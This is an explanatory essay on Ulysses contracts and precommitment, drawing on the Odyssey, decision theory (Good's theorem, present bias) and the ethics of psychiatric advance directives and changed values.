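# Ulysses contracts: binding oneself against an expected loss of judgment

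## What a Ulysses contract is and what parts it has

A Ulysses contract is an arrangement in which a person has others hold her to a decision and tells them to ignore her if she later asks to be released. People make such arrangements when they expect their judgment to be worse than usual for a time, such as during a manic episode or at the end of a long evening of drinking. Some psychiatric patients write such instructions for their own treatment. Political theorists have described constitutions in similar terms, and since 2023 AI developers have published somewhat similar commitments about when they will stop work on a model or hold it back.

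Ulysses contracts are named after Odysseus, the hero of the *Odyssey*, whom the Romans called Ulysses. Writers on the subject often return to his encounter with the Sirens.

### The episode in the Odyssey

In book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey* (A. T. Murray's 1919 translation), the goddess Circe warns Ulysses that he will first come to the Sirens on his way home. Their singing beguiles every man who hears it, and anyone who sails near them unaware of the danger never sees his family again. She tells Ulysses to plug his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to listen himself, the crew should tie him hand and foot to the mast, and if he begs them to untie him, they should add more rope.

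Ulysses repeats this to his men but tells them that Circe ordered him to listen, when she had left that up to him. Near the island the wind drops, the men start rowing, and he softens the wax and plugs their ears with it. They tie him up. The Sirens then call to him by name and offer him knowledge of everything that happened at Troy and everything that happens on earth. He wants to go to them and signals with his eyebrows for the crew to untie him. They keep rowing, and two of them, Perimedes and Eurylochus, get up and tie him tighter. Once the song is out of hearing, the crew take the wax from their ears and untie him.

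Ulysses needed the ropes only because he wanted to hear the song. He could have put wax in his own ears and passed the island like everyone else on board. In their 2024 notes for Dickinson College Commentaries, Thomas Van Nortwick and Rob Hardy read Circe's advice as a way for him to experience the Sirens' power without the usual consequences. A person with bipolar disorder, by contrast, cannot simply choose to avoid her next episode. Spellecy's dissertation *Ulysses Contracts* (2002) starts from the Homeric passages and concludes that modern contracts differ from the original in ways that need their own justification.

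Later in the same book, the crew try to bind themselves with only an oath, swearing to Ulysses that they will not touch the cattle of the sun god Helios. Contrary winds then keep them on the god's island for a month. They keep the oath while the grain and wine last. When they are starving and Ulysses is away asleep, Eurylochus, who had earlier tightened Ulysses's ropes, persuades them that drowning would be a better death than hunger. Nobody is in a position to restrain them as the crew had restrained Ulysses, and they slaughter the cattle.

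### The general form

In a Ulysses contract, A gets B to agree at time 1 to hold A to some decision at time 2, and to disregard any attempt A then makes to call the arrangement off. Standing and Lawlor, in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, use the same two dates, with the patient signing at time 1 and wanting to refuse treatment at time 2. A's "earlier self" and "later self" are one person at these two dates. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), insisted only that people sometimes act *as if* two selves took turns in command, though he admitted to wondering whether this might be literally true.

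Ulysses contracts are one kind of self-binding, also called precommitment. The best-known definition comes from the social theorist Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). As restated in Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007), a person binds herself when she acts at time 1 in a way that removes some of the options she would otherwise have at time 2, without adding any. Elster also requires that binding herself be easier and less burdensome than doing the preferred thing at time 2 unaided. Ulysses could have sailed on or gone to the Sirens, and the ropes left him only the first option. Standing still to be tied was also much easier than resisting the song.

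This definition does not require a second person. Verbeek recasts Ulysses as an office worker who expects his friends to call him into a bar on his way home and can bind himself by taking another street. Schelling would have paid extra for a hotel room with the television disconnected. A Ulysses contract, however, relies on someone else's refusal. This raises a moral problem that a change of route does not, because B has to act against what A is asking for at that moment.

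A strict reading of the definition also excludes fines and waiting periods, since an option that has become expensive or slow is still an option. Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) counts raising an option's cost, delaying it, and keeping oneself ignorant of it as ways of restricting one's own choice. This broader usage is more practical because few real arrangements rule out an option as completely as the ropes did for Ulysses.

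### Neighbouring arrangements

Nothing enforces a resolution. Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, was sure that more people give up smoking on New Year's Day than on any other day, but noted that January is also a month for relapses. His own resolution lasted until the middle of the month. The philosopher Luca Ferrero, in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, explains that someone who ties their hands "mentally", by making a decision, can untie them by making another. Verbeek thinks this underrates decisions. Drawing on Michael Bratman's theory of planning, he argues that a settled plan makes it irrational to reopen the question unless new information turns up. He may well be right about rationality, but a plan doesn't stop someone from reopening the question anyway.

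The person who receives a promise can ordinarily waive it. Ulysses' crew make their promise to him, so his signal from the mast would normally release them, but the contract requires them to have promised to ignore that signal. Schelling asks whether people in that position must keep such a promise, or even *may* keep it, once the other party has released them. American law, as he described it in 1982, gave little support to anyone who tried to keep one. A guest at a weight-loss farm could agree to pay only if the staff succeeded in keeping him there, but he could not give them the right to hold him when he asked to leave, or sue them afterwards for letting him go. Many of these arrangements are therefore contracts only in a loose sense, because no court would enforce them.

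A bet leaves the option open at a price. Someone who stakes $500 on not smoking can still smoke, but she loses the money if she does. Schelling noted that between real friends the true stake is respect, and that a large debt between people who are not friends is probably uncollectable, so it helps to hand the money to a third party at the start. Even then, a bet works only if the stake is more than the later self is willing to pay. It presumably would not have stopped a man under the Sirens' spell, who would have paid any amount.

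Paternalism differs from a Ulysses contract in that it involves no prior request. Schelling opens his 1982 lecture with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick* that resembles the one at the mast. Three seamen hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith cauterizes the stump of his leg, and Ahab begs them not to. In Schelling's telling, Ahab had given them no instructions beforehand, so they acted on their own view of what was good for him, whereas Ulysses' crew acted on Ulysses' view. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a binder who has to decide whether the present situation is the one A had in mind is using his own judgment, which can bring back some paternalism.

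### The working parts

Suppose Maria is going to a party. Before her first drink, she gives her car keys to her friend Tom and tells him to keep them until morning if she drinks any alcohol, whatever she says later. Her arrangement has the same six parts as the one on the ship.

| Part | What it settles | On the ship | At the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | How the person expects her judgment to fail | Circe warns that the song beguiles every hearer | Maria knows that after a few drinks she thinks she can drive |
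| Authority | Why the earlier decision should prevail | Ulysses gives the order before he hears the song | Maria asks while sober |
| Trigger | What brings the binding into force | The ship nears the island | Maria takes a drink |
| Binder | Who enforces it | The crew | Tom |
| Release | Who may end it early, and on what grounds | Nobody; pleading brings more rope | Tom, in a genuine emergency |
| Duration | When it ends by itself | The song passes out of hearing | The next morning |

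Philosophers dispute authority more than any other part, though in easy cases most people can readily say who has it. Schelling observes that Tom usually feels any obligation to the Maria who asked for his help, the one he will have to explain himself to the next day.

A vague trigger leaves room for argument when a person's judgment is impaired. Schelling once allowed himself tobacco only after the evening meal. The rule worked, but it led to tortured reasoning about whether he could smoke on Thanksgiving afternoons and on westward flights across the Atlantic, which prolonged the afternoon. After a day's skiing, he sometimes ate a token sandwich to count as the evening meal. He concluded that a complete ban is easier to enforce than a ration. Similarly, Maria does better with "if I drink anything" than with "if I've had too much", because the second leaves her to decide how much is too much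 while she is drunk.

The binder needs to be unaffected by whatever affects the person bound. The wax kept the crew from hearing the Sirens, and also from hearing anything Ulysses said. Tom will be less reliable if he is drinking too. The binder also needs a reason to enforce the contract. A lender has good reason to enforce a loan, but, as Schelling points out, nobody has an interest in enforcing another person's vow to do twenty push-ups before breakfast. The state could pay informers to report lapses, but Schelling objected that this would turn a promise to oneself into something like criminal law.

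Duration is harder to specify than it looks. Homer never explains how men with wax in their ears knew that the song had stopped. Perhaps they watched the island fall behind. They needed a sign that did not depend on Ulysses' word, because he would have told them it was over from the first note. Maria and Tom can use the clock. When the end or early release of a binding depends on the person's state of mind, somebody has to assess that state, and the arrangement was set up to discount the person's own report.

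### How the idea developed

The practice is much older than sustained analysis of it. Seneca, in *On Anger*, mentions people who cannot hold their wine and tell their servants to take them away from the party, and others who leave orders not to be obeyed when they are ill. Even authors who cared about self-control did not always discuss the device. *Rules within or without*, a 2025 article on Adam Smith, notes that *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* treats self-command as an internal matter and contains nothing like Ulysses' technique.

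The modern literature begins with the economist Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which opens with Ulysses' order to tighten the ropes. Strotz imagined a person who plans her spending over time and weights each future satisfaction by how far off it is. Unless that weight shrinks by the same proportion with each further period of delay, she will generally abandon today's best plan later, even if nothing unexpected happens. She can precommit, which for Strotz meant either closing off the later choice or attaching a penalty to it, or she can choose the best plan she will actually follow. His examples of precommitment included insurance policies, Christmas savings clubs, and his own choice to take a nine-month salary in twelve instalments. He was puzzled that people did not precommit more, and attributed this to uncertainty about their future tastes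 and opportunities. He also asked what to make of an irrevocable trust when its maker tries to revoke it, but had no settled answer.

Elster wrote about the subject in a 1977 article and then in the 1979 book. During the same years Schelling was collecting everyday tactics, first in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (1978). One tactic there is to surrender authority to a trustworthy friend who will police one's calories or cigarettes. By 1982 he was asking whether the law should enforce such arrangements. He took neither side, recommended cautious experiment, and expected a reasonable legal philosophy to take years or generations to develop.

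Psychiatry was the test case, and much of the early discussion dates from 1982. Gergel (2022), in *Advance directives for mental illness raise deep ethical questions*, traces perhaps the earliest influential version to Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist known for opposing involuntary treatment. His 1982 "psychiatric will" was mainly a way to refuse such treatment in advance, but he allowed that people who dreaded psychosis could use the same document to request it. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser examined the "voluntary commitment contract" in *Ulysses and the Psychiatrists* (1982). Under such a contract, a patient authorizes a psychiatrist to have her committed during a future episode if she refuses treatment he prescribes. Schelling called the proposal in some ways the epitome of his subject. He concluded from Dresser's analysis that an arrangement might serve these patients well and still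 conflict with much broader constitutional principles.

*Can a Subject Consent to a 'Ulysses Contract'?* (Winston, Winston, Appelbaum and colleagues, 1982) discusses an actual dispute, which Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) summarizes. A man known as J.S. consented to take part in a trial of an experimental medication and later refused to continue. The research unit's lawyer decided that the earlier consent did not override the refusal, and the unit withdrew him from the trial. Once back on his antipsychotic medication, J.S. learned what had happened and begged for another chance.

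## When giving up a future choice is worth it

People usually do better to keep their options. Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* starts from the ordinary case, in which most people prefer to have more money, a wider choice of jobs and marriage partners, and earlier rewards. An unwanted option does a person little harm, because she can decline it. Keeping a decision open also gives her time to learn something relevant. Binding herself means giving up both advantages, so she needs a reason to do it.

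### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never leaves an expected-utility maximizer worse off in expectation. Such a reasoner weights the value of each act's possible outcomes by their probabilities and picks the act with the highest total. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and finds earlier versions of the idea in the work of Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage.

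Suppose the agent doesn't know which of several hypotheses Hᵢ is true, and let uᵢⱼ be the value of act j if Hᵢ is true. If she chooses now, she has to pick one act for all cases, and the best she can expect is

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

If she first makes an observation with possible results Eₖ, she can pick the best act for each result, and she expects

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The second figure is never smaller than the first. She could do the same thing after every result, which would give her exactly the first figure, and choosing separately for each result can only match or beat that. The second figure is larger unless a single act is best whatever she observes.

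Sven Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* describes a race between two horses that are equally likely to win. A bet on either pays $1 if the horse wins and loses $2 otherwise, so someone who has to decide now should stay out. But horse A has a three-in-four chance of winning in rain, horse B has the same chance in sunshine, and an accurate weather forecast is available. Someone who has bound herself to stay out gives up the 25 cents she could expect to make, on average, by hearing the forecast before betting.

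Good's result depends on several conditions. Waiting must carry no penalty and leave the same acts available, and the agent must still value the outcomes as she does now when she chooses. Her decision to wait must not change how other people behave. She must also be certain that she will reason correctly from what she learns. Binding can be better than waiting only if one of these conditions fails. If waiting carries no penalty and the options stay the same, binding can be better only if she expects to choose badly later, as she judges it now, or if other people will react to her commitment.

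Neth examines Good's condition that the agent be certain she will reason correctly. Correct reasoning here means conditionalization, in which a person who learns E sets her new probability for anything equal to her old probability for it given E. Neth thinks nobody should be certain of doing this, since a stroke, a drug or an ordinary fallacy could prevent it.

In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second of two flips of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first flip lands heads, she should put the chance of a second head at two in three. She can then make a small bet that wins or loses $1, from which she expects to gain about 33 cents, or a large bet that wins $2 or loses $10. If she reads too much into the first flip and becomes more than 90% sure of another head, she will take the large bet, from which she now expects to lose $2 on average. (Neth uses exactly 90%, at which the two bets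 have the same expected value.) If she thinks the chance of this mistake is greater than one in seven, she should decide before seeing the first flip. Neth compares her situation to that of Odysseus.

Neth also proves, under some further assumptions, that if someone has any doubt about her future reasoning, there is at least one possible decision she would do better to make without the information. She may never face that decision, so she still has to work out the numbers for her own case.

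### A worked example

Suppose Ruth has had manic episodes in the past, and next spring a friend will ask her to invest in his restaurant. She thinks there is a 70% chance that she would gain $10,000 and a 30% chance that she would lose $30,000. If she declines, she neither gains nor loses anything. By spring she will have seen the restaurant's accounts and will know whether the investment would make or lose money. If she is well, she will invest only if it would make money. If she is in an episode, which has probability q, she will invest either way. She could instead give her savings to her brother now and tell him to refuse her the money in spring.

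If Ruth is well, she invests and gains 10 in 70% of cases and turns down the investment in the rest, so the choice is worth 7 to her. If she is ill, she always invests, which is worth 7 − 9 = −2. If q is the probability that she is ill, keeping the choice is worth 7(1 − q) − 2q, or 7 − 9q. Having her brother refuse is worth 0, so binding herself is better only if q is greater than 7/9, or about 78%.

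The threshold is that high, even for someone who will ignore the accounts completely, because investing is the right decision 70% of the time. Even in an episode, Ruth will usually be right by luck, and her brother's refusal would cost her all of those gains. If the possible loss is 100, keeping the choice is worth 7 − 30q and the threshold falls to about 23%. If the loss is below about 23, binding is never worth it, because even investing blindly is better than not investing.

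| Chance of an episode | Ruth keeps the choice, loss of 30 | Ruth keeps the choice, loss of 100 | Brother always refuses | Brother refuses only during an episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.1 | 4.0 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 25% | 4.75 | −0.5 | 0 | 5.25 |
| 50% | 2.5 | −8.0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 80% | −0.2 | −17.0 | 0 | 1.4 |

The last column shows a Ulysses contract with a perfect trigger. It is worth 7 − 7q, more than the alternatives at every q in the table, but it works only if Ruth's brother can always tell whether she is ill. The calculation also assumes that q is known and leaves out any harm from circumstances that Ruth didn't foresee.

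These thresholds assume that Ruth is as likely to be ill when the investment is good as when it is bad. (Neth makes a comparable assumption about errors in reasoning.) Illness changes her decision only when the investment is bad, so the thresholds should be compared with her chance of being ill in that case. That chance could be higher than her overall chance of illness, because people with bad investments to sell might seek her out during an episode, when she is easier to persuade. If she were ill only when the investment was bad, an overall 23% chance of illness would be enough to justify binding even with a loss of 30. Binding would never be worthwhile if her episodes came only when the investment was good.

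### Present bias

A person can also depart from her plan without being wrong about the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who always intends to save for retirement but, each time she could put money aside, prefers one more small indulgence. When both rewards are far off, she prefers the larger, later one, but her preference reverses once the smaller one is close enough.

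Economists often represent this with the beta-delta formula. At time t, the person values a series of present and future rewards u at

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here δ is the steady discount for each period of delay, and β is a further discount on everything that isn't immediate. If β is 1, only the steady discount remains, and Strotz showed that a person who discounts this way has no reason to abandon her plan. If β is less than 1, she is present-biased.

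Suppose β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99 per day, and she can choose between 50 on day 10 and 60 on day 11. On day 0, the 50 is worth 0.7 × 0.99¹⁰ × 50, or about 31.7, to her, and the 60 is worth 0.7 × 0.99¹¹ × 60, or about 37.6, so she plans to wait for the 60. On day 10, the 50 is immediate and worth 50 to her, while the 60 is worth 0.7 × 0.99 × 60, or about 41.6, so she takes the 50. On day 0, she would pay nearly 6 to have the earlier reward made unavailable.

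A person would give up a future choice only if she expected to change her mind. In *Now or Later?*, Crawford (2014) explains that behavioural economists attribute procrastination to present bias, possibly combined with naivety about one's own later choices. A naive person doesn't look for a way to bind herself because she expects to keep to her plan. This may partly answer Strotz's question of why people don't precommit more.

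In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Chrisoula Andreou compares a person saving for retirement to someone who wants clean air but leaves it to others to stop driving. Each payday, the saver wants her later selves to do the saving, since her small contribution makes little difference if they save and is wasted if they don't. Andreou considers a Ulysses contract particularly appropriate for this kind of problem.

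Giving up a future choice can be worth it even if a person's preferences never change. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn (also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every step looks worth taking, and he can end up in agony that no amount of money would make up for. He would do well to have someone stop him at a low setting that he chose before he started.

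### Passion, addiction and strategic advantage

In *Ulysses Revisited*, Elster lists passion, preference change and two kinds of time-inconsistency as reasons for binding oneself. One kind is present bias, and the other comes from dealing with other people.

Passions such as anger and fear can change what a person believes as well as what she wants, and once they pass she may regret what she did. She can guard against them by avoiding information that would set them off. Seneca describes how Julius Caesar, after winning the civil war, found letters to his rival Pompey from men who had apparently opposed him or stayed neutral. Caesar burned the letters to avoid any chance of becoming angry, whereas Good's reasoner would have read them.

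Someone who merely expects to want something different later has a weaker reason to bind herself than someone who expects to lose her judgment. Verbeek imagines Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls "yucky" and has noticed that slightly older boys do not. Mark has no reason to commit himself to avoiding girls at 16, because what is good for him will have changed by then. Mark expects his values to change, whereas Verbeek's office worker distrusts the judgment he will make outside the bar.

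Addiction combines several of these problems. Craving acts like a passion, and present bias favours the next drink over next year's health. Each lapse can make the next more likely, so early binding may protect many later choices. Some people with alcohol dependence take disulfiram, a drug that makes them ill if they drink within several days of taking it. They can take it in the morning, before the craving is at its worst.

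Strategic binding requires no lapse of judgment. Suppose a company's engineers work in a region with kidnappers. If an engineer is taken, the company loses 10 in total by paying the ransom and 50 by refusing, so a sensible director would pay. The kidnappers know this, so they take an engineer and the company loses 10. If the director makes payment impossible and the kidnappers know it, they have nothing to gain from a kidnapping, so the company loses nothing. Paying would still have been the right choice once an engineer was missing. Binding helps because it changes what the kidnappers do before the director has to decide, which Good's proof doesn't allow for.

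This kind of binding works only if other people know about it and believe it. Ruth's arrangement with her brother would work just as well in secret, but a secret ban on ransoms would remove the option to pay without deterring anyone. The ban is also risky because it may not deter every kidnapper. If kidnappers act anyway with probability r, the ban costs the company 50r on average, compared with 10 without it, so it is worthwhile only if r is below 20%.

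One party's commitment may also achieve nothing unless the other party commits too. In Andreou's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two bank robbers each face two years in prison, or twelve if the other gives evidence. Giving evidence takes a year off one's own sentence. If both give evidence, each serves eleven years, and if both stay silent, each serves two. A robber who binds only herself to silence will serve twelve, because her partner still does better by giving evidence.

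A passion can even be useful to the person who has it. Elster (2000), in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to the same book, notes that people precommit themselves against anger but also *to* anger, to get their way. Others may give in to someone with a reputation for an uncontrollable temper because they expect him to retaliate even when doing so hurts him.

### Alternatives to binding

Binding oneself can be burdensome, and a suitable device may be hard to find. Andreou notes that a procrastinator may put off arranging one even if she is serious about her goal. Less burdensome methods are sometimes enough.

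The philosopher Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice, in which a person adopts a plan and carries it out even though she would by then prefer to do something else. In the example with 50 on day 10 and 60 on day 11, a naive person plans to wait but takes the 50. A sophisticated person foresees this and pays for a lock. A resolute person waits and gets the 60 without paying for one. Andreou suggests that if rational people can be resolute, paying to bind oneself may be "a needlessly roundabout route", useful only to those who are irrationally irresolute.

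According to Verbeek, Elster doubts that resolute choice is possible because he takes a person to prefer whatever she chooses, so she can never choose against her preference. Verbeek instead treats preferences as comparative judgments of value, so someone can think a drink would be better now and still decline it because she decided to earlier. Verbeek's view seems closer to ordinary experience, since people do sometimes keep resolutions they would like to break. But keeping a resolution is easier through a craving than through a manic episode, when the person may no longer see why she made it. Resolve is also of little use against the kidnappers unless they can see that the director has it.

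Plans are less demanding than resolve, because people often carry them out without thinking again. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman argues that this is often habit, and that such habits can be rational for people who have limited time and attention and need to coordinate with others. He limits the argument to avoid "rule-worship", the mistake of following a rule even when breaking it would clearly be better. Plans work well against haste and last-minute mistakes. Ruth could plan to invest only if the accounts are good, which would keep the full 7 if she is well. But if she is ill, she may persuade herself that bad accounts are good.

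When a temptation comes from outside, avoiding it often works. Neth's examples include grading papers without the students' names, not checking a stock portfolio every day and refusing to talk to a manipulative person. None of these requires anyone to refuse what the person later asks for. They do have drawbacks, since an investor who checks less often may miss important news. Avoidance would help Ruth less, because she can't stay away from an episode, and during one she may meet other people offering bad investments.

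## Why an earlier decision may overrule a later one

The calculation for Ruth used the values she held when she made the arrangement. Her brother still needs a reason to act on those values in spring, when she is asking for her money. That reason is fairly easy to give if she is ill by then, but much harder if she is well and has come to want something else.

### Two forecasts and three cases

Someone who expects to reason badly, like Verbeek's office worker, is criticizing his later decision by standards he will probably still hold when he makes it. If he instead expects to care about different things, as 11-year-old Mark does, he is only predicting that he will disagree with himself.

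*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has been in hospital about twenty times. During one manic episode he lost everything in his flat, including his bed. Early in an episode he usually resists treatment and seems to be in control, so compulsory treatment starts only after things have got much worse. Although he hates compulsory treatment, when he is well he asks for it to start at the first signs of an episode, which for him include fast speech, irritability and "bible-bashing".

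*Later selves and moral principles* (1973), by the philosopher Derek Parfit, describes a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century, a socialist who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse consent if he ever changes his mind. In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to let him revoke the document.

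Suppose Leah, an atheist, has been reading theology for a year and has found it more convincing than she expected. She thinks she will probably be a Catholic in five years, after careful thought. She hands her savings to her cousin Sam and tells him to give part of them each year to a campaign for legal assisted dying, even if she later asks him to stop.

P expects to reason badly, while Leah expects to reason well and reach values she now rejects. The nobleman's case lies between theirs, since he expects neither to fall ill nor to discover a good argument against socialism.

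Parfit points out that a friend who has promised never to give someone cigarettes can ignore her when she begs for one, because addiction clouds judgment. He thinks Odysseus's crew can ignore him at the mast for the same reason. But most people believe that someone whose judgment is clear can always release others from their promises to him. On this view, Tom can keep Maria's car keys, but Sam has to stop the payments, and the nobleman's wife needs some special reason to refuse.

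Coming first doesn't by itself give a decision authority over a later one. Schelling worried that the wrong self might bind the other first, so that Mr Hyde could oblige Dr Jekyll to keep the potion in the house. During an episode, P could sign a paper forbidding his doctors ever to treat him again, but hardly anyone would think it should overrule what he asks for once he has recovered.

### Franklin-Hall's account

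In *Binding the Self*, Franklin-Hall (2023) asks why a person's will should lack the authority at time 2 that it had at time 1. He compares both wills with the values that are still hers at time 2. He argues that she has authority to make a Ulysses contract only insofar as her will at time 1 expresses those values better than her will at time 2 does.

The binder therefore has to work out which values are still hers. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, takes up this problem for people with dementia, using an idea of answerability that he says he also uses in the article on binding. He argues that a person's present values ordinarily replace her former ones because people make up their minds over time, not because they grow wiser. An observer may have good evidence that someone has not grown wiser. Anyone who weighs a person's former conviction against her present one, as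 though she held both, ignores the fact that she changed her mind.

This reasoning applies only if she did change her mind. According to Franklin-Hall, a person is answerable for dropping a value if it would make sense to ask her why, which requires that she can still understand and appreciate what once made it matter to her. She can be answerable without having deliberated, for example if she was busy with other things and let her ideals fade. If an impairment has left her unable to understand the old value, she has not revised it, and it remains hers.

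Franklin-Hall borrows an example from the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska. Mr O'Connor was a deeply religious man who thought it completely unacceptable to refuse lifesaving treatment. Alzheimer's disease then damaged his capacity for complex reasoning, and most of his beliefs faded with it. Franklin-Hall contrasts him with Don, who meant to stay a bachelor but is now very happy with a wife and child. Don has revised his old value, because he can still see what attracted him to it even though he finds it alien. But if Mr O'Connor really can't understand his religious convictions any more, they should still count for something.

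The account favours P's earlier request. P values his close contact with his two grown children and his interest in music. He probably doesn't renounce either during an episode, but he fails to see that he is putting his life with them at risk. Gergel and Owen stress that mania mostly impairs insight and the ability to apply information to oneself, so a patient who reasons well in general may still be unable to decide about treatment. P could argue fluently for refusing treatment even if refusing served nothing he cares about.

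P's case is less clear at the start of an episode, which is when he wants treatment to begin. He may still understand everything he understood a week earlier. The clinician would have to judge that the refusal fits P's values worse than the directive does, but could not point to a value that P no longer understands. P also values his freedom, whether he is ill or well.

The nobleman's wife should release him if his ideals really have faded, because he can explain what he used to believe and why he stopped believing it. If he is still a socialist and merely can't bear to part with the land, his earlier decision expresses his values better, and she is in the same position as the friend with the cigarettes. It may be impossible to tell which is true. A landowner can easily find arguments for keeping land, and he may not know whether they persuaded him or only gave him an excuse. He might also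 still believe in the cause but care more than before about his children's comfort. The account doesn't specify how far a value has to weaken before he counts as having revised it.

The answer is clearest in Leah's case. She will understand both outlooks and be able to explain why she moved from one to the other, so Sam has to stop paying. The answer would be less certain if she converted within a group that controlled what she read and whom she met. Franklin-Hall notes in the 2024 article that a person's values may represent her only if she is free from manipulation, but he leaves that question aside.

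His condition is also necessary but not sufficient. Enforcing a contract that meets it could still be wrong, for example because the treatment would do more harm than good.

### Precedent autonomy and present interests

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave an older and simpler answer, which he called precedent autonomy. As Gergel and Owen explain it, what a person prefers while she is autonomous overrides what she prefers when she is not. In Dworkin's example, a Jehovah's Witness has refused blood products in advance but later, while deranged, pleads for a transfusion. Dworkin thinks the doctors must follow the earlier refusal.

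Dworkin supports this by distinguishing two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests are in the things people think make their lives genuinely better, such as achievements, relationships and living up to their ideals. If someone no longer has a coherent view of what a good life would be, Dworkin looks to the view she held before.

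Franklin-Hall objects that a view like Dworkin's makes the authority of past values all-or-nothing. He imagines Ms Henderson, who planned to give money to her church for the rest of her life but, because of dementia, no longer understands that commitment at all. On a view like Dworkin's, whether the commitment still matters depends on whether her outlook as a whole still has authority, which can depend on her attitude to unrelated things. Franklin-Hall thinks it should depend on how she now relates to that particular commitment.

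Precedent autonomy supports treating P once he has lost the capacity to decide about treatment, a standard that mental health law defines in detail. It does not support holding Leah or the nobleman to their earlier arrangements, because they are as autonomous when they ask for release as they were when they made those arrangements.

Rebecca Dresser, who had analysed psychiatric commitment contracts in 1982, later rejected Dworkin's reliance on former values. Franklin-Hall quotes her argument that incompetent patients' interests depend on their current physical and mental capacities. If patients can no longer care about privacy or dignity, Dresser thinks it is "nonsense" to claim that these affect their well-being. She also observes that people can be wrong about what life with dementia will be like.

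Her argument is strongest when a person will never return to their former outlook, but P will return to his within a few months. Someone who gives no weight to past values can still count the interests he will have then, and so can favour early treatment because he would otherwise come home to an empty flat. This supports overriding P's refusal without giving his earlier decision any special authority, so the clinician might have reason to treat him even if he had never signed anything.

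Carter, in *Still There*, disputes the assumption that a change in someone with advanced dementia can't really be her own. Carter counts a person's values as authentic if she doesn't feel alienated from them across a variety of circumstances, which other people can observe even when she can't report it. Carter and Franklin-Hall might disagree about Franklin-Hall's example of Ms Bell, who used to think it very important to keep certain heirlooms in the family but now has dementia and enjoys giving them away to neighbours and friends. Franklin-Hall would count her former wish alongside her present pleasure, provided she can no longer understand why she wanted to keep them. Carter's test might show that generosity is now what she values. A manic patient would be less likely to pass this test, because his elation ends with the episode and he then disowns what he did during it.

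### Authenticity

*Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts* (van Willigenburg and Delaere, 2005) distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty from autonomy as authenticity. Sovereignty is control over what happens to oneself, and a Ulysses contract takes some of that control away. Authenticity is living by one's deepest concerns, the ones that make a person who she is. On this view, the contract protects a person's autonomy by holding her to those concerns while her judgment is impaired.

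*Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (2020) objects that it can be hard to know which concerns are the deepest. If a clinician assumed that they are always the ones in the contract, the earlier decision would overrule the later one by definition. P's case offers better evidence of his deepest concerns, since he has made the same request for three years and his relatives describe his behaviour when manic as utterly unlike him.

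Authenticity doesn't clearly justify holding the nobleman to his earlier decision. He tells his wife that he regards his ideals as essential to him, but she has only the young man's word for what is essential to the older one, who may care just as deeply about his family and its land. Leah's new faith would probably become the centre of her life, so if authenticity means living by one's deepest present concerns, it favours releasing her. To favour binding her, it would have to mean living by the deepest concerns she had at 30, and we would need a further reason to choose that age.

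Schelling doubts that there is always one authentic self. He describes a patient who begs every night to die and every midday is relieved that nobody took him seriously. The patient may be in agony at night and forget it by day, or he may be overreacting at night to gloom and a slowed metabolism. Schelling thinks both selves could be authentic, in which case a helper must decide how to treat two claimants fairly rather than identify the real patient.

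He also doubts the helper's impartiality. Writing about people who refuse to get up in the morning, he notes that he writes only when awake, so no one represents the self that would rather stay in bed. Other people also benefit when someone is sober and good-tempered. A husband who enforces his wife's promise to stop drinking may be protecting himself. That is a good reason to enforce it, but it isn't evidence about which of her wishes is more truly hers.

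### The right to change one's mind

The philosopher Jennifer Radden, in *Second Thoughts* (1994), treated the problem as one of revoking decisions about one's own future. People ordinarily assume that anyone who can make such a decision can also revoke it. The philosopher Dan Brock bases a similar objection on the purpose of autonomy. As *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* (2025) reports, he thinks an autonomous person must be able to revise her idea of a good life and act on the revision. He calls precommitment a "tyranny of the present" and considers it impermissible when the later decision is not defective.

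This doesn't count against P's arrangement, at least once his judgment has failed, but it does count against Leah's. Experience can also make a later judgment better informed than the earlier one. *Consent in flux* (2026) discusses people who agree in advance that researchers may remove a brain–computer interface at the end of a trial, then live with the device and want to keep it. The implant may have changed their preferences, but that alone doesn't show that they have become less autonomous. The article concludes that a participant's earlier consent shouldn't automatically override her current wishes if she still has capacity.

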